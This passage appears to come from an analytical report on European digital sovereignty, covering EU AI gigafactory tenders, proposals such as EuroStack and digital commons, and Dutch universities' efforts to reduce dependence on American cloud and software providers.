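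The authors prefer the AI-BOOST challenge, in which a committee chose four start-ups to share €1 million and eight million hours of chip time. Their projects included translation for Balto-Slavic languages and the analysis of hate speech. Selecting projects by their purpose is probably the easiest condition to apply, because the committee can do it before it awards any money or chip time. The challenge was small, though. A site with 75,000 chips, the minimum for the large facilities the EU now plans, could supply eight million chip hours in less than five days.

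### EuroStack and digital commons

Other chapters of the study propose more ambitious building programmes, which are not van Dijck's own. Bria, an Italian innovation economist, argues for the EuroStack, a European set of chips, cloud, data and AI services. She estimates that Europe imports more than 80% of its digital services and products. To change this, she proposes a European Sovereign Tech Fund of €10 billion, a governing body as independent as the European Central Bank, and public institutions that buy European technology early to create a market for it. Her model is Airbus, the aircraft maker through which European countries pooled resources to compete with Boeing.

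Bria also wants conditions on public money, including fair access, green standards, profit-sharing and reinvestment. She goes further than Ferrari and colleagues by arguing that governments should tie investment to measurable outcomes, monitor the results and share losses as well as profits. They differ mainly over scale. Bria thinks Europe can build a competitive industry if it invests enough, while Ferrari and colleagues think it cannot outpace the United States and China and should stop trying. Van Dijck has since moved closer to Bria by making a public "Eurostack" the aim of her investment instrument.

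Sophie Bloemen, who works on digital commons in Amsterdam, argues that a EuroStack alone would not be enough, because a European technology company that needs capital can sell part of itself to foreign investors, which brings the dependence back. She points to GAIA-X, a European cloud project that Germany began and France later supported. The French provider Scaleway left the project because of foreign influence. Bloemen therefore asks for public digital infrastructure that is open, widely accessible and under some form of public control.

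Van Dijck's preferred form of digital infrastructure is the digital commons, meaning software, data or services governed by the people who make and use them. Linux and Wikimedia are well-known examples, and Midata, a cooperative in Zurich, applies the idea to data. Governments can fund such projects, use them and help run them. Germany, France, Estonia and the Netherlands have initiated a European consortium to support them.

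Van Dijck's fourth instrument, stimulating alternatives, is meant for projects of this kind. Dutch examples include PublicSpaces, a coalition of public broadcasters, museums and other organisations that want an internet built around public values, and PubHubs, a community network developed at Radboud University. In PubHubs, an organisation such as a library can run its own online meeting place, and people can prove a single fact about themselves, such as their age, without giving their name. Both projects reach far fewer people than commercial platforms do. People join a network because others are already there, so a better design is rarely enough to attract them. Bloemen proposes that public bodies adopt the alternatives themselves and bring their users along. That could work for a city's contact with its residents, but probably not for teenagers' group chats.

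### Are AI's benefits only perceived?

The case against relentless computing depends partly on the claim by Ferrari and colleagues that the economic benefits of AI were "perceived" and lacked evidence. They mentioned diagnostic apps as an example, but later evidence weakens it. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of its diagnostic system MAI-DxO, which Microsoft AI describes in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases the figures were 80% and 47%. Simulated cases do not show that patients live longer or that hospitals save money, but there is now evidence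 of the diagnostic ability itself.

Their doubts about financial returns have held up better. In the third quarter of 2026 OpenAI reportedly took in $10 billion, almost three times as much as a year earlier, and made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (2026). Demand is real, but on these figures the company spends about twice what it earns. Investors may lose money on a technology that serves its users very well, as happened with many early railways. The chapter treats weak returns and doubtful benefits as parts of one problem, but the evidence for weak returns is now stronger than the evidence for doubtful benefits.

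Conditions on use make more sense if AI is this capable. When a system trained with public money diagnoses better than a doctor, it matters a great deal who can afford it and whether it works equally well for all patients. Conditions on purchasing become riskier, because a government that rejects the fastest chips over their closed software may end up with a weaker system. The case for putting money into alternative designs weakens most. These designs may not scale as well as leading models, a limitation acknowledged in the advice, and a country that relied on them could fall further behind in medicine or security. Such research is worth funding, but alongside access to the best current systems.

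### What the EU has funded and proposed

On 30 July 2026, EuroHPC JU invited bids for up to seven "AI gigafactories", far larger than the existing AI factories. Four would have computing power equal to at least 75,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and three at least 100,000. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) reports a total of about €30 billion, of which two-thirds should come from private investors. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out that only around €1 billion of EU money is firm. Member states must at least match that amount, and the rest depends on an EU budget they have not yet agreed.

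The public share takes the form of guaranteed purchases. A private consortium builds and runs the site, and the EU and member states pay for computing time over five years. EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) limit the EU's contribution to 17% of the cost of the computing equipment. They also attach conditions, some of them close to what Ferrari and colleagues wanted:

| Aim | What the tender asks for | How firmly |
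|---|---|---|
| European control | A coordinator under EU control leads each bid | Required to take part |
| Data under European law | Core data stay in the EU, with an exception for services that large customers sell on | Affects the score |
| Open software | A European-controlled software stack within four years of opening, with open source "as much as possible" | Affects the score |
| European chips | Bidders may plan to introduce them gradually | Encouraged |
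| Sustainability | Clean energy, low water use and low emissions | 10 of 100 technical points |
| Wide access | A plan to serve more of the European AI sector over time | Affects the score |

Every bid first receives a quality score out of 100. Financial feasibility accounts for 40 points, European added value and autonomy for 12, and sustainability for 4, although sovereignty also affects some of the technical marks. So the EU does attach conditions to its AI funding, but the firmest ones concern who controls the site. The social aims that matter most to Ferrari and colleagues mainly earn bidders points.

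The exception for large customers is the biggest gap. A hyperscaler may rent part of a gigafactory and sell services from it without meeting all the sovereignty conditions, although the operator must still screen its users. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German AI industry association, had asked EuroHPC JU in March 2026 to exclude consortia in which non-European hyperscalers hold a dominant position. The rule on coordinators partly meets this request, but an American company could still be a site's most important customer in its first years. EuroHPC JU's reason for the exception is that a new site needs income early, which is fair because an unused data centre would not strengthen sovereignty.

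The chips will mostly be American too. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help secure supplies, according to european.cloud (2026). Ferrari and colleagues feared this outcome. It also weakens their idea of the EU as a powerful buyer, because a buyer that needs letters of intent to secure chips is in a poor position to dictate terms.

Bidding for the three larger sites closed on 3 December 2026. EuroHPC JU moved the deadline for the medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027 because member states needed more time to arrange their budgets, as its *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) explains. The Commission wants the infrastructure running by mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026).

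The Commission also wants to change how governments buy cloud services. On 3 June 2026 it proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act, which aims to triple the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years, as WSGR Data Advisor's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026) sets out. Member states would have to assess the sovereignty risks of cloud services for critical public tasks and choose among four levels of protection. Großwald's *European Commission Tables Cloud and AI Development Act, Ring-Fencing Defence Procurement* describes them:

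1. The infrastructure is located in the EU.
2. The provider demonstrates independence from non-EU countries.
3. The provider meets criteria for EU ownership, control and personnel.
4. The whole supply chain is transparent, under control and free of interference from outside the EU.

The proposal also contains an "open source first" principle for public purchasing. Jones Day's *European Commission’s Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* (2026) describes this principle as a structural challenge to companies that sell proprietary software. The principle is closer to van Dijck's advice than the gigafactories are, because it would apply to the ordinary services that public bodies buy every year. Parliament and the member states can still weaken the proposal.

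### Objections to digital sovereignty as a goal

Many critics doubt that Europe can catch up. Adshead (2026), in *Data dive*, asks whether state-led industrial policy can bridge a "$2tn revenue chasm". Europe can build good public supercomputers. Germany's JUPITER is among the world's ten most powerful, and EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026) announces another of the same class for 2027. But JUPITER has less than a third of the AI capacity planned for the smallest complete gigafactory. Ferrari and colleagues accept that Europe cannot match American spending and argue that it should pursue other goals. This is a good answer for public services, which need reliable systems more than the largest ones, but it is less convincing for companies that compete on the quality of their models.

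The political scientist Vanja Carlsson argues from the left, in Jacobin's *Tech Companies Can’t Build Public Digital Sovereignty* (2026), that the EU wants public control over information but expects private suppliers to provide the infrastructure, and so risks reproducing the dependence it wants to end. The gigafactories fit this description, since private investors carry most of the cost and will expect a return. The conditions attached to them partly answer the objection. A public body will oversee each gigafactory and must approve substantial changes in its ownership, which addresses Bloemen's worry about sales to foreign investors but does not make the site a public service. Governments that want a public service will have to spend more, either to own more of the infrastructure or to fund commons.

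Governments can also use the idea of sovereignty to seek more power over their citizens. In *Digital Sovereignty*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, York and Galperin (2026) write that the term remains vague and that governments in many parts of the world use it to argue for greater control over data and communications. Van Dijck and her co-authors try to meet this concern by asking for "democratic digital sovereignty", but calling it democratic does not bind a future government. Under the gigafactory rules, for example, operators must screen users, and the public oversight body will monitor what types of users get access. These powers are sensible protection against hostile states, but a government could also use them to keep out a research group it dislikes. Courts and published criteria for access would offer some protection, as would Bloemen's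 commons, because no single authority controls them.

Alberto Alemanno, a professor of EU law at HEC Paris, accepts the goal but rejects self-sufficiency as a way to reach it. He argues in *Digital Sovereignty Is About Power, Not Self-Sufficiency* (2026) that no bloc can reproduce everything from minerals and chips to AI models. American providers hold around 70% of Europe's cloud market, and European providers hold 15%. He advises Europe to choose its dependencies, agree on rules with partner countries, and develop products that others cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML makes one such product, the machines that other firms need to make advanced chips. Alemanno also cites a study that found 67 products for which the United States relies on the EU for more than 80% of its imports.

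This is the most realistic of the four positions, and conditional computing fits it well. LUMI's use of American chips with open software is a managed dependence, since the operators cannot quickly replace AMD but can avoid tying all their programs to one supplier. A weakness of Alemanno's approach is that leverage works only if governments are willing to use it together. The approach also offers little protection to a single institution when a foreign government acts first. Under US sanctions, judges and prosecutors of the International Criminal Court in The Hague lost bank cards and digital accounts, and the court is now replacing Microsoft Office with a European open-source suite. An institution needs a working alternative, before a dispute begins, for any service it cannot do without for even a week.

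## Digital autonomy at Dutch universities

Most Dutch universities have no such alternative and rely on Microsoft, though a few, such as Groningen, rely on Google. Van Dijck has campaigned on this since 2019, first alongside university leaders and later with colleagues and students.

### From open letters to a government agreement

In December 2019 van Dijck and the rectors of the Dutch universities signed a warning in the newspaper *de Volkskrant* that digitalisation threatened the universities. In the English version, *Digitisation threatens our universities*, Maex, van Dijck and Prins (2020) asked public organisations to set joint conditions for using commercial platforms. A few months later the pandemic moved teaching online. By 2023 almost three-quarters of Dutch universities had switched to American cloud companies, according to van Dijck (2026) in *Digitale autonomie en het onderwijs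 in tijden van AI en Big Tech*.

The campaign of 2025 began in Nijmegen, where three academics petitioned the board of Radboud University. Their letter, on the website of Radboud University (2025), is dated 10 March. Van Dijck and Albert Meijer, a professor of public management at Utrecht, adapted it for their own board. They later dated their version to May 2025, but it was circulating by 28 March, when Utrecht University's *Open letter & petition* (2025) invited people to sign before 16 April. Nearly 500 staff and students did. In Groningen, Campbell-Verduyn and Gstrein (2025) gathered more than 500 declarations of support for a sister petition.

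In the *Open letter to the Executive University Board* at Utrecht University, Van Dijck and Meijer called for an explicit policy goal that universities would stop being consumers of big technology companies' services within three years. They accepted that Utrecht could not rebuild its IT departments at once, and suggested starting with steps such as running its own mail server. The board replied on 9 July 2025.

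On 8 May 2025, twenty academics addressed a national letter, *Open brief over digitale autonomie van Nederlandse universiteiten* (Van Dijck, Meijer and colleagues, 2025), to all university boards, SURF, UNL, KNAW and the research council NWO. They asked the recipients to make universities more independent of American technology companies. According to Computer Weekly's *Dutch universities call for reduced dependence on Big Tech*, they wanted to reduce this dependence significantly within three years. This goal is softer than the one in the Utrecht letter. The signatories proposed seven steps, including exit strategies, safe storage for research data and an independent login system.

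UNL then set up a committee, which started work in January 2026 under Alexandra van Huffelen, chair of Radboud's executive board. According to Delta's *Universities are looking into their digital autonomy together*, the committee still has to find out where the greatest risks lie, prepare a "digital emergency package" and agree on a long-term goal. Techzine's *Dutch universities form committee for digital autonomy* also describes a roadmap that is still being prepared. IO+'s *Dutch universities unveil plan to break free from Big Tech* (2026) presented the work as a finished strategy in May, when the committee still had these tasks ahead of it.

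On 22 June 2026 the universities and the government signed a letter of intent. They agreed to work together where possible on developing, buying and introducing digital services, and to talk to suppliers jointly more often, according to IO+'s *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy* (2026). The reported terms include no budget or deadline.

Others besides Van Dijck and her colleagues were pushing for this. In 2025 the Netherlands Court of Audit called the government's cloud policy worrying, the Rathenau Instituut published a study of big technology companies' power, and parliament asked the government to help educational institutions reduce their dependence. De Jonge Akademie, an academy of fifty scholars, raised the same concerns in its manifesto *In Control* (2025).

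US politics probably mattered most. The rectors had given much the same warning in 2019, with more authority than a petition, but dependence kept growing. By 2025 the government in Washington had changed. Nolda Tipping-Griffioen, the University of Groningen's chief information officer, says in the university's *Afscheid van Big Tech* (2026) that it was already working on digital autonomy, but that geopolitics suddenly made this more urgent. The letters gave administrators a specific request when they were ready to listen.

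### Why "autonomy", and why together

Van Dijck and Meijer (2025) explained the reasoning behind the letters that December in *Towards a collective digital autonomy for Dutch universities*. They define digital autonomy as the ability to make your own choices in the digital domain. For a university, this means controlling how its systems are designed, where its data are, who can see them and at what cost. It also requires staff who know the alternatives well enough to use them.

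They avoid "sovereignty" because it mainly concerns states and suggests limits on sharing technology, which universities ought to exchange. "Independence" concerns outside influence and raises the question of independence from whom. "Autonomy" concerns what an institution can do itself, so a university could keep using Microsoft's software and still be autonomous, provided it was able to stop using it. This goal is more realistic than a ban on American products but harder to check, since a university can easily say that it could stop.

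Collective digital autonomy is the ability of universities, in close collaboration, to take control of their digital environment so that they can:

- shape their own systems, with freedom of choice and control over software, AI and data;
- support their work on the basis of public and academic values;
- keep their systems secure and resilient, without undesirable dependencies on outside parties.

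The authors offer no test for what counts as "undesirable", although much depends on that word. They do suggest that universities agree on which functions matter most for autonomy, such as identity management and data storage.

Van Dijck and Meijer think a university cannot achieve digital autonomy alone. It lacks the money, expertise and bargaining power, and it also faces a collective action problem. A university that already pays for storage in its Microsoft package would pay twice if it also bought storage from SURF. It therefore tends to stay with Microsoft, which leaves SURF with fewer users to share the cost of its service. Universities can only break this pattern by committing to the same services, and van Dijck and Meijer accept that each will have to give up some autonomy. A shared system also concentrates risk, because one failure at SURF could affect every university.

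### Four lessons and six levels of action

Van Dijck and Meijer treat the change as a social transition as well as a technical one. They take four lessons from research on transitions, most of which dealt with sustainability:

- Build and dismantle: universities have to phase out old systems as well as introduce new ones.
- Work at three levels: small experiments, the established pattern of suppliers, support staff and habits, and slower changes in law and academic culture all affect one another.
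- Take small steps that lead somewhere: universities should check whether each "small win" sets off a wider change, and tell policymakers what they learn.
- Set a mission: a concrete goal gives direction to many experiments that nobody controls centrally. The classic example is President Kennedy's promise in 1961 to put a man on the moon before the end of the decade.

The fourth lesson exposes a gap in the paper. Kennedy's promise and the open letters both had deadlines, but van Dijck and Meijer now leave it to the universities to agree on a timeframe. That may be politically wise, since administrators are more likely to keep a deadline they chose themselves, but it also means that nobody has to answer for missing the original one.

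The paper then proposes six levels of action:

1. Agree on a mission and a common framework for judging all services, public and commercial.
2. Map the risks, protect services that universities still run themselves, and pause further outsourcing to big technology companies.
3. Choose, test and maintain new services together. Login systems deserve early attention.
4. Decide jointly who develops what. A few universities try out a service, and the others commit to adopting it if it works. They switch when their current contracts end.
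5. Extend the cooperation to the rest of Dutch education.
6. Work with universities elsewhere in Europe, for example through Géant, a network organisation that serves more than 10,000 institutions.

The fourth level matters most because it directly addresses the collective action problem, but it is also the hardest to enforce. UNL is an association, and Techzine reports that the "relevant authorities" still decide on investment, if necessary in a "coalition of the willing". A university that prefers Microsoft can therefore stay out.

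### Access to data and the "kill switch"

Van Dijck's case for urgency rests partly on what the US government could do. In the May 2025 interview with KNAW, she said cybersecurity colleagues were warning about a "kill switch". She also said the American CLOUD Act gives Washington access to all data in American cloud services, even on European soil. That access is a separate risk from the kill switch and falls under a different law.

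The CLOUD Act of 2018 obliges a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data it controls, wherever the server is, when American authorities present a valid warrant or other legal order. The provider can challenge the order in court. Van Dijck is therefore right that US authorities can reach data stored on European soil, but "all data" suggests unrestricted access, and the act requires a legal order in each case. The GDPR may also forbid the transfer, in which case the provider cannot comply with both laws. Separately, foreign intelligence law has allowed US agencies to collect foreigners' communications from American providers without individual warrants.

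The power to cut off a customer comes from sanctions law, not from the CLOUD Act. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who declares a national emergency forbid American companies to serve particular people or organisations. A university could lose its email this way, but only after a political decision aimed at it or its staff.

The main example is again the International Criminal Court. Van Dijck and Meijer write that Microsoft discontinued its email service to the court under US pressure, and van Dijck repeated in her 2026 lecture that the court had lost its Microsoft services. But in June 2025 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company had not stopped or suspended its services to the court. Microsoft confirmed the "disconnection" of one sanctioned official, the chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, but did not make clear who closed his account. Vox's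 *Call to Executive Board*, on the Nijmegen petition, also noted that Microsoft had not shut down its services to the court.

The nearest equivalent to Khan's case at a university is a researcher whom the US government puts on a sanctions list, perhaps for work on a sensitive subject. A shutdown of a whole campus is legally possible but much less likely. It would still do enough damage to justify an emergency plan, which would also help during an ordinary technical failure, such as the worldwide Microsoft outage of November 2026.

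The two risks also need different remedies. A university can keep data from a provider by encrypting it with keys that only the university holds, though this rarely works for programs that must read the documents. Encryption does not protect against a cut-off, so the university also needs backups and a second service.

### What Jitsi and Nextcloud show

In 2019, SURF had made good progress on a video-calling service using the open-source program Jitsi. When COVID-19 closed the campuses, universities chose Microsoft Teams, Google Meet and Zoom, and work on Jitsi stalled. Van Dijck and Meijer write that it "allegedly" could not compete on ease of use. Van Dijck told Computer Weekly that there was too little time and money to develop it further.

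Dutch universities are testing Nextcloud, a German open-source package for sharing files, chatting and making video calls. In February 2025 some 70 researchers in van Dijck's AlgoSoc programme began using it at five universities (Utrecht, Delft, Amsterdam, Erasmus and Tilburg). One practical reason was that their universities' systems did not always work together, according to Vox's *Five Dutch universities are experimenting with alternative European cloud*. SURF supported the trial and assessed the privacy risks. Ten months later, van Dijck and Meijer described the trial in their paper but gave no findings.

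In November 2025, SURF called for participants in a larger trial with room for 2,000 users. Cursor's *More guinea pigs wanted, to break away from Microsoft* reports that about 1,000 people were using the software when SURF decided to expand the trial in 2026, and that thirty institutions had joined, including twelve research universities. SURF wants to learn how staff and students experience Nextcloud, how secure it is and who should manage it. The trial runs to the end of 2026, though University of Twente's *Pilot Nextcloud Surf* says it may last some months longer. SURF will decide after the trial whether to offer Nextcloud as a standard service.

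So far the trial shows demand. It may be weaker evidence of how ordinary staff would cope, because the participants are volunteers and probably more patient than a lecturer who has to switch in the middle of term. In slides published by Forum Standaardisatie (2025), SURF also describes Nextcloud as an addition to existing software, not a replacement. That makes sense in a trial, but it doesn't test the first lesson from transition research, which is to dismantle the old system. German experience is more encouraging, since more than fifty universities there already use Nextcloud.

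### Cost, staff, security and ease of use

According to Cursor's *Universities and government join forces on digital autonomy*, Van Dijck warned at the UNL meeting in June 2026 that switching software is very expensive, that universities will need far more IT staff to do what Microsoft does for them now, and that the new systems will be harder to use. She still considered the switch necessary, because universities are losing control over their data and becoming more tied to one supplier.

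In the December paper, she and Meijer also expected open-source software to save money in the medium term by replacing expensive licences. Both claims may be true, but neither comes with a figure. Nextcloud has no licence fee, but someone has to keep it secure, protect privacy and answer users' questions. SURF pays three-quarters of the cost of the larger trial but does not disclose the total, according to Cursor's *SURF seeks testers for a Microsoft alternative*. Without the total, administrators cannot judge how much extra they would pay for autonomy.

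Niels ten Oever, who studies communication infrastructure at the University of Amsterdam, doesn't see staff as the obstacle. He points out that his university already has about 400 IT staff and thinks it only needs to make different choices, Van den Beukel reports in *Kunnen universiteiten zich nog bevrijden uit de greep van big tech?* But van Dijck and Meijer observe that much in-house expertise is now in configuring suppliers' clouds. Many of those 400 people might need retraining before they could run the systems themselves.

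The paper's weakest reply is to the objection about security. Delft moved its email to Microsoft for security reasons, and van Dijck and Meijer concede that large providers offer real advantages here. They answer that universities must weigh security against privacy and other values. A board that fears ransomware will want evidence that a shared Dutch service can be equally secure, but the paper provides none.

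On ease of use, they recommend explaining the purpose of the change, involving users early and working hard on design. Habit may be as big a problem as quality. Wladimir Mufty, who runs SURF's digital sovereignty programme, told Vox that people accept failures in Teams without much resistance but call Nextcloud unreliable after a minor fault.

Van Dijck and Meijer welcome new European cloud companies such as Stackit. But, as in her article with Helberger and de Vreese, van Dijck does not want one giant to replace another, so she and Meijer advise universities to demand conditions based on their values before they sign a contract. They say procurement law forbids universities to exclude non-European suppliers from a tender. Most universities also still leaned towards the big American providers when a European purchasing scheme gave them a catalogue to choose from.

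### Progress since the agreement

By autumn 2026 the universities were mostly still taking stock. Utrecht University is identifying its dependencies so that it can draw up a roadmap. It has also developed a framework for assessing digital autonomy. The education ministry suggests that other institutions use this framework to decide which applications are most urgent.

Groningen has gone furthest in setting a deadline. It wants to end its dependence on the large American companies by 2030. At a fair on 27 October, its programme manager said the university was mapping its most critical suppliers and writing criteria for buying software. Groningen is also building its own file storage with Nextcloud. An emergency plan for the loss of a supplier was still an idea for a next step, according to the University of Groningen's *Terugblik tweede Digital Autonomy Fair* (2026), although the universities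 had reported in June that they were working on a joint plan.

The University of Amsterdam has yet to decide where, when and by how much to reduce its dependence. Frank van Tatenhove, a policy adviser there, told van den Beukel that the university aims to be free of undesirable dependencies on external parties. This is almost exactly van Dijck and Meijer's definition, so the university seems to have taken up their wording without yet adopting the measures they propose.

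A lack of money is a likely reason for the slow pace. The software developer Hubert (2026) writes in *Gratis digitale autonomie, zonder digitale dienst* that the government said at least four times within a few weeks that it had no money for digital autonomy. Universities can pay for some things themselves. Institutions in further and higher education recently put €5 million into EduGenAI, a shared service that gives students and teachers access to AI models, and hope to make it available to all of them by the end of 2026.

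### Schools and vocational colleges

Van Dijck extended the argument to the rest of education in the 2026 Kohnstamm lecture, an annual education lecture in Amsterdam. She distinguished four kinds of autonomy. Pupils need individual autonomy, which means learning to find, weigh and use information themselves. Teachers need professional autonomy, so that their judgement, not software, guides the lesson. A school has institutional autonomy if it controls its own curriculum, and infrastructural autonomy if it has a say over the digital systems it relies on.

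Van Dijck opened with a fourteen-year-old who wanted to ban ChatGPT for everyone under 18. She understood the wish but looked for a middle way, in which pupils learn to work both with and without AI and the purpose is clear whenever they use it. As an example of a threat to the curriculum, she cited a computing teacher at a vocational college who felt that students were increasingly training to be "Microsoft service mechanics".

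Van Dijck concluded that schools and pupils cannot be sure of their autonomy without infrastructural autonomy. This overstates the role of infrastructure. A teacher can ask for a handwritten essay in a school that runs entirely on Google, and a pupil can use a publicly owned chatbot to avoid thinking. Control over infrastructure protects data and freedom of choice, but whether children learn to think depends more on how teachers set and assess the work.

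The education minister, Rianne Letschert, addressed the subject on 2 July 2026 in a letter to parliament, Ministerie van OCW's *Digitale leermiddelen* (2026). As rector of Maastricht University, Letschert had been among those who gave the earlier warning, according to Observant's *Open letter to the Executive Board* (2025). The minister's letter acknowledges that dependence on technology companies can limit how freely institutions and teachers shape their teaching. A footnote to this statement cites *Governed by edtech?*, a 2022 article by Niels Kerssens and van Dijck on pedagogical autonomy. The letter's main evidence, however, comes from two studies that the ministry commissioned from the research firm Dialogic.

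Letschert leaves the initiative in higher education to the institutions, but gives the government a coordinating role for primary and secondary schools, which are often too small to manage the change themselves. The first priority is login systems, as van Dijck and Meijer had advised. Universities and colleges have agreed to all use eduID, a digital identity that does not depend on any one institution, by 2031. That is three years after the target date in the 2025 letter for significantly reducing dependence.
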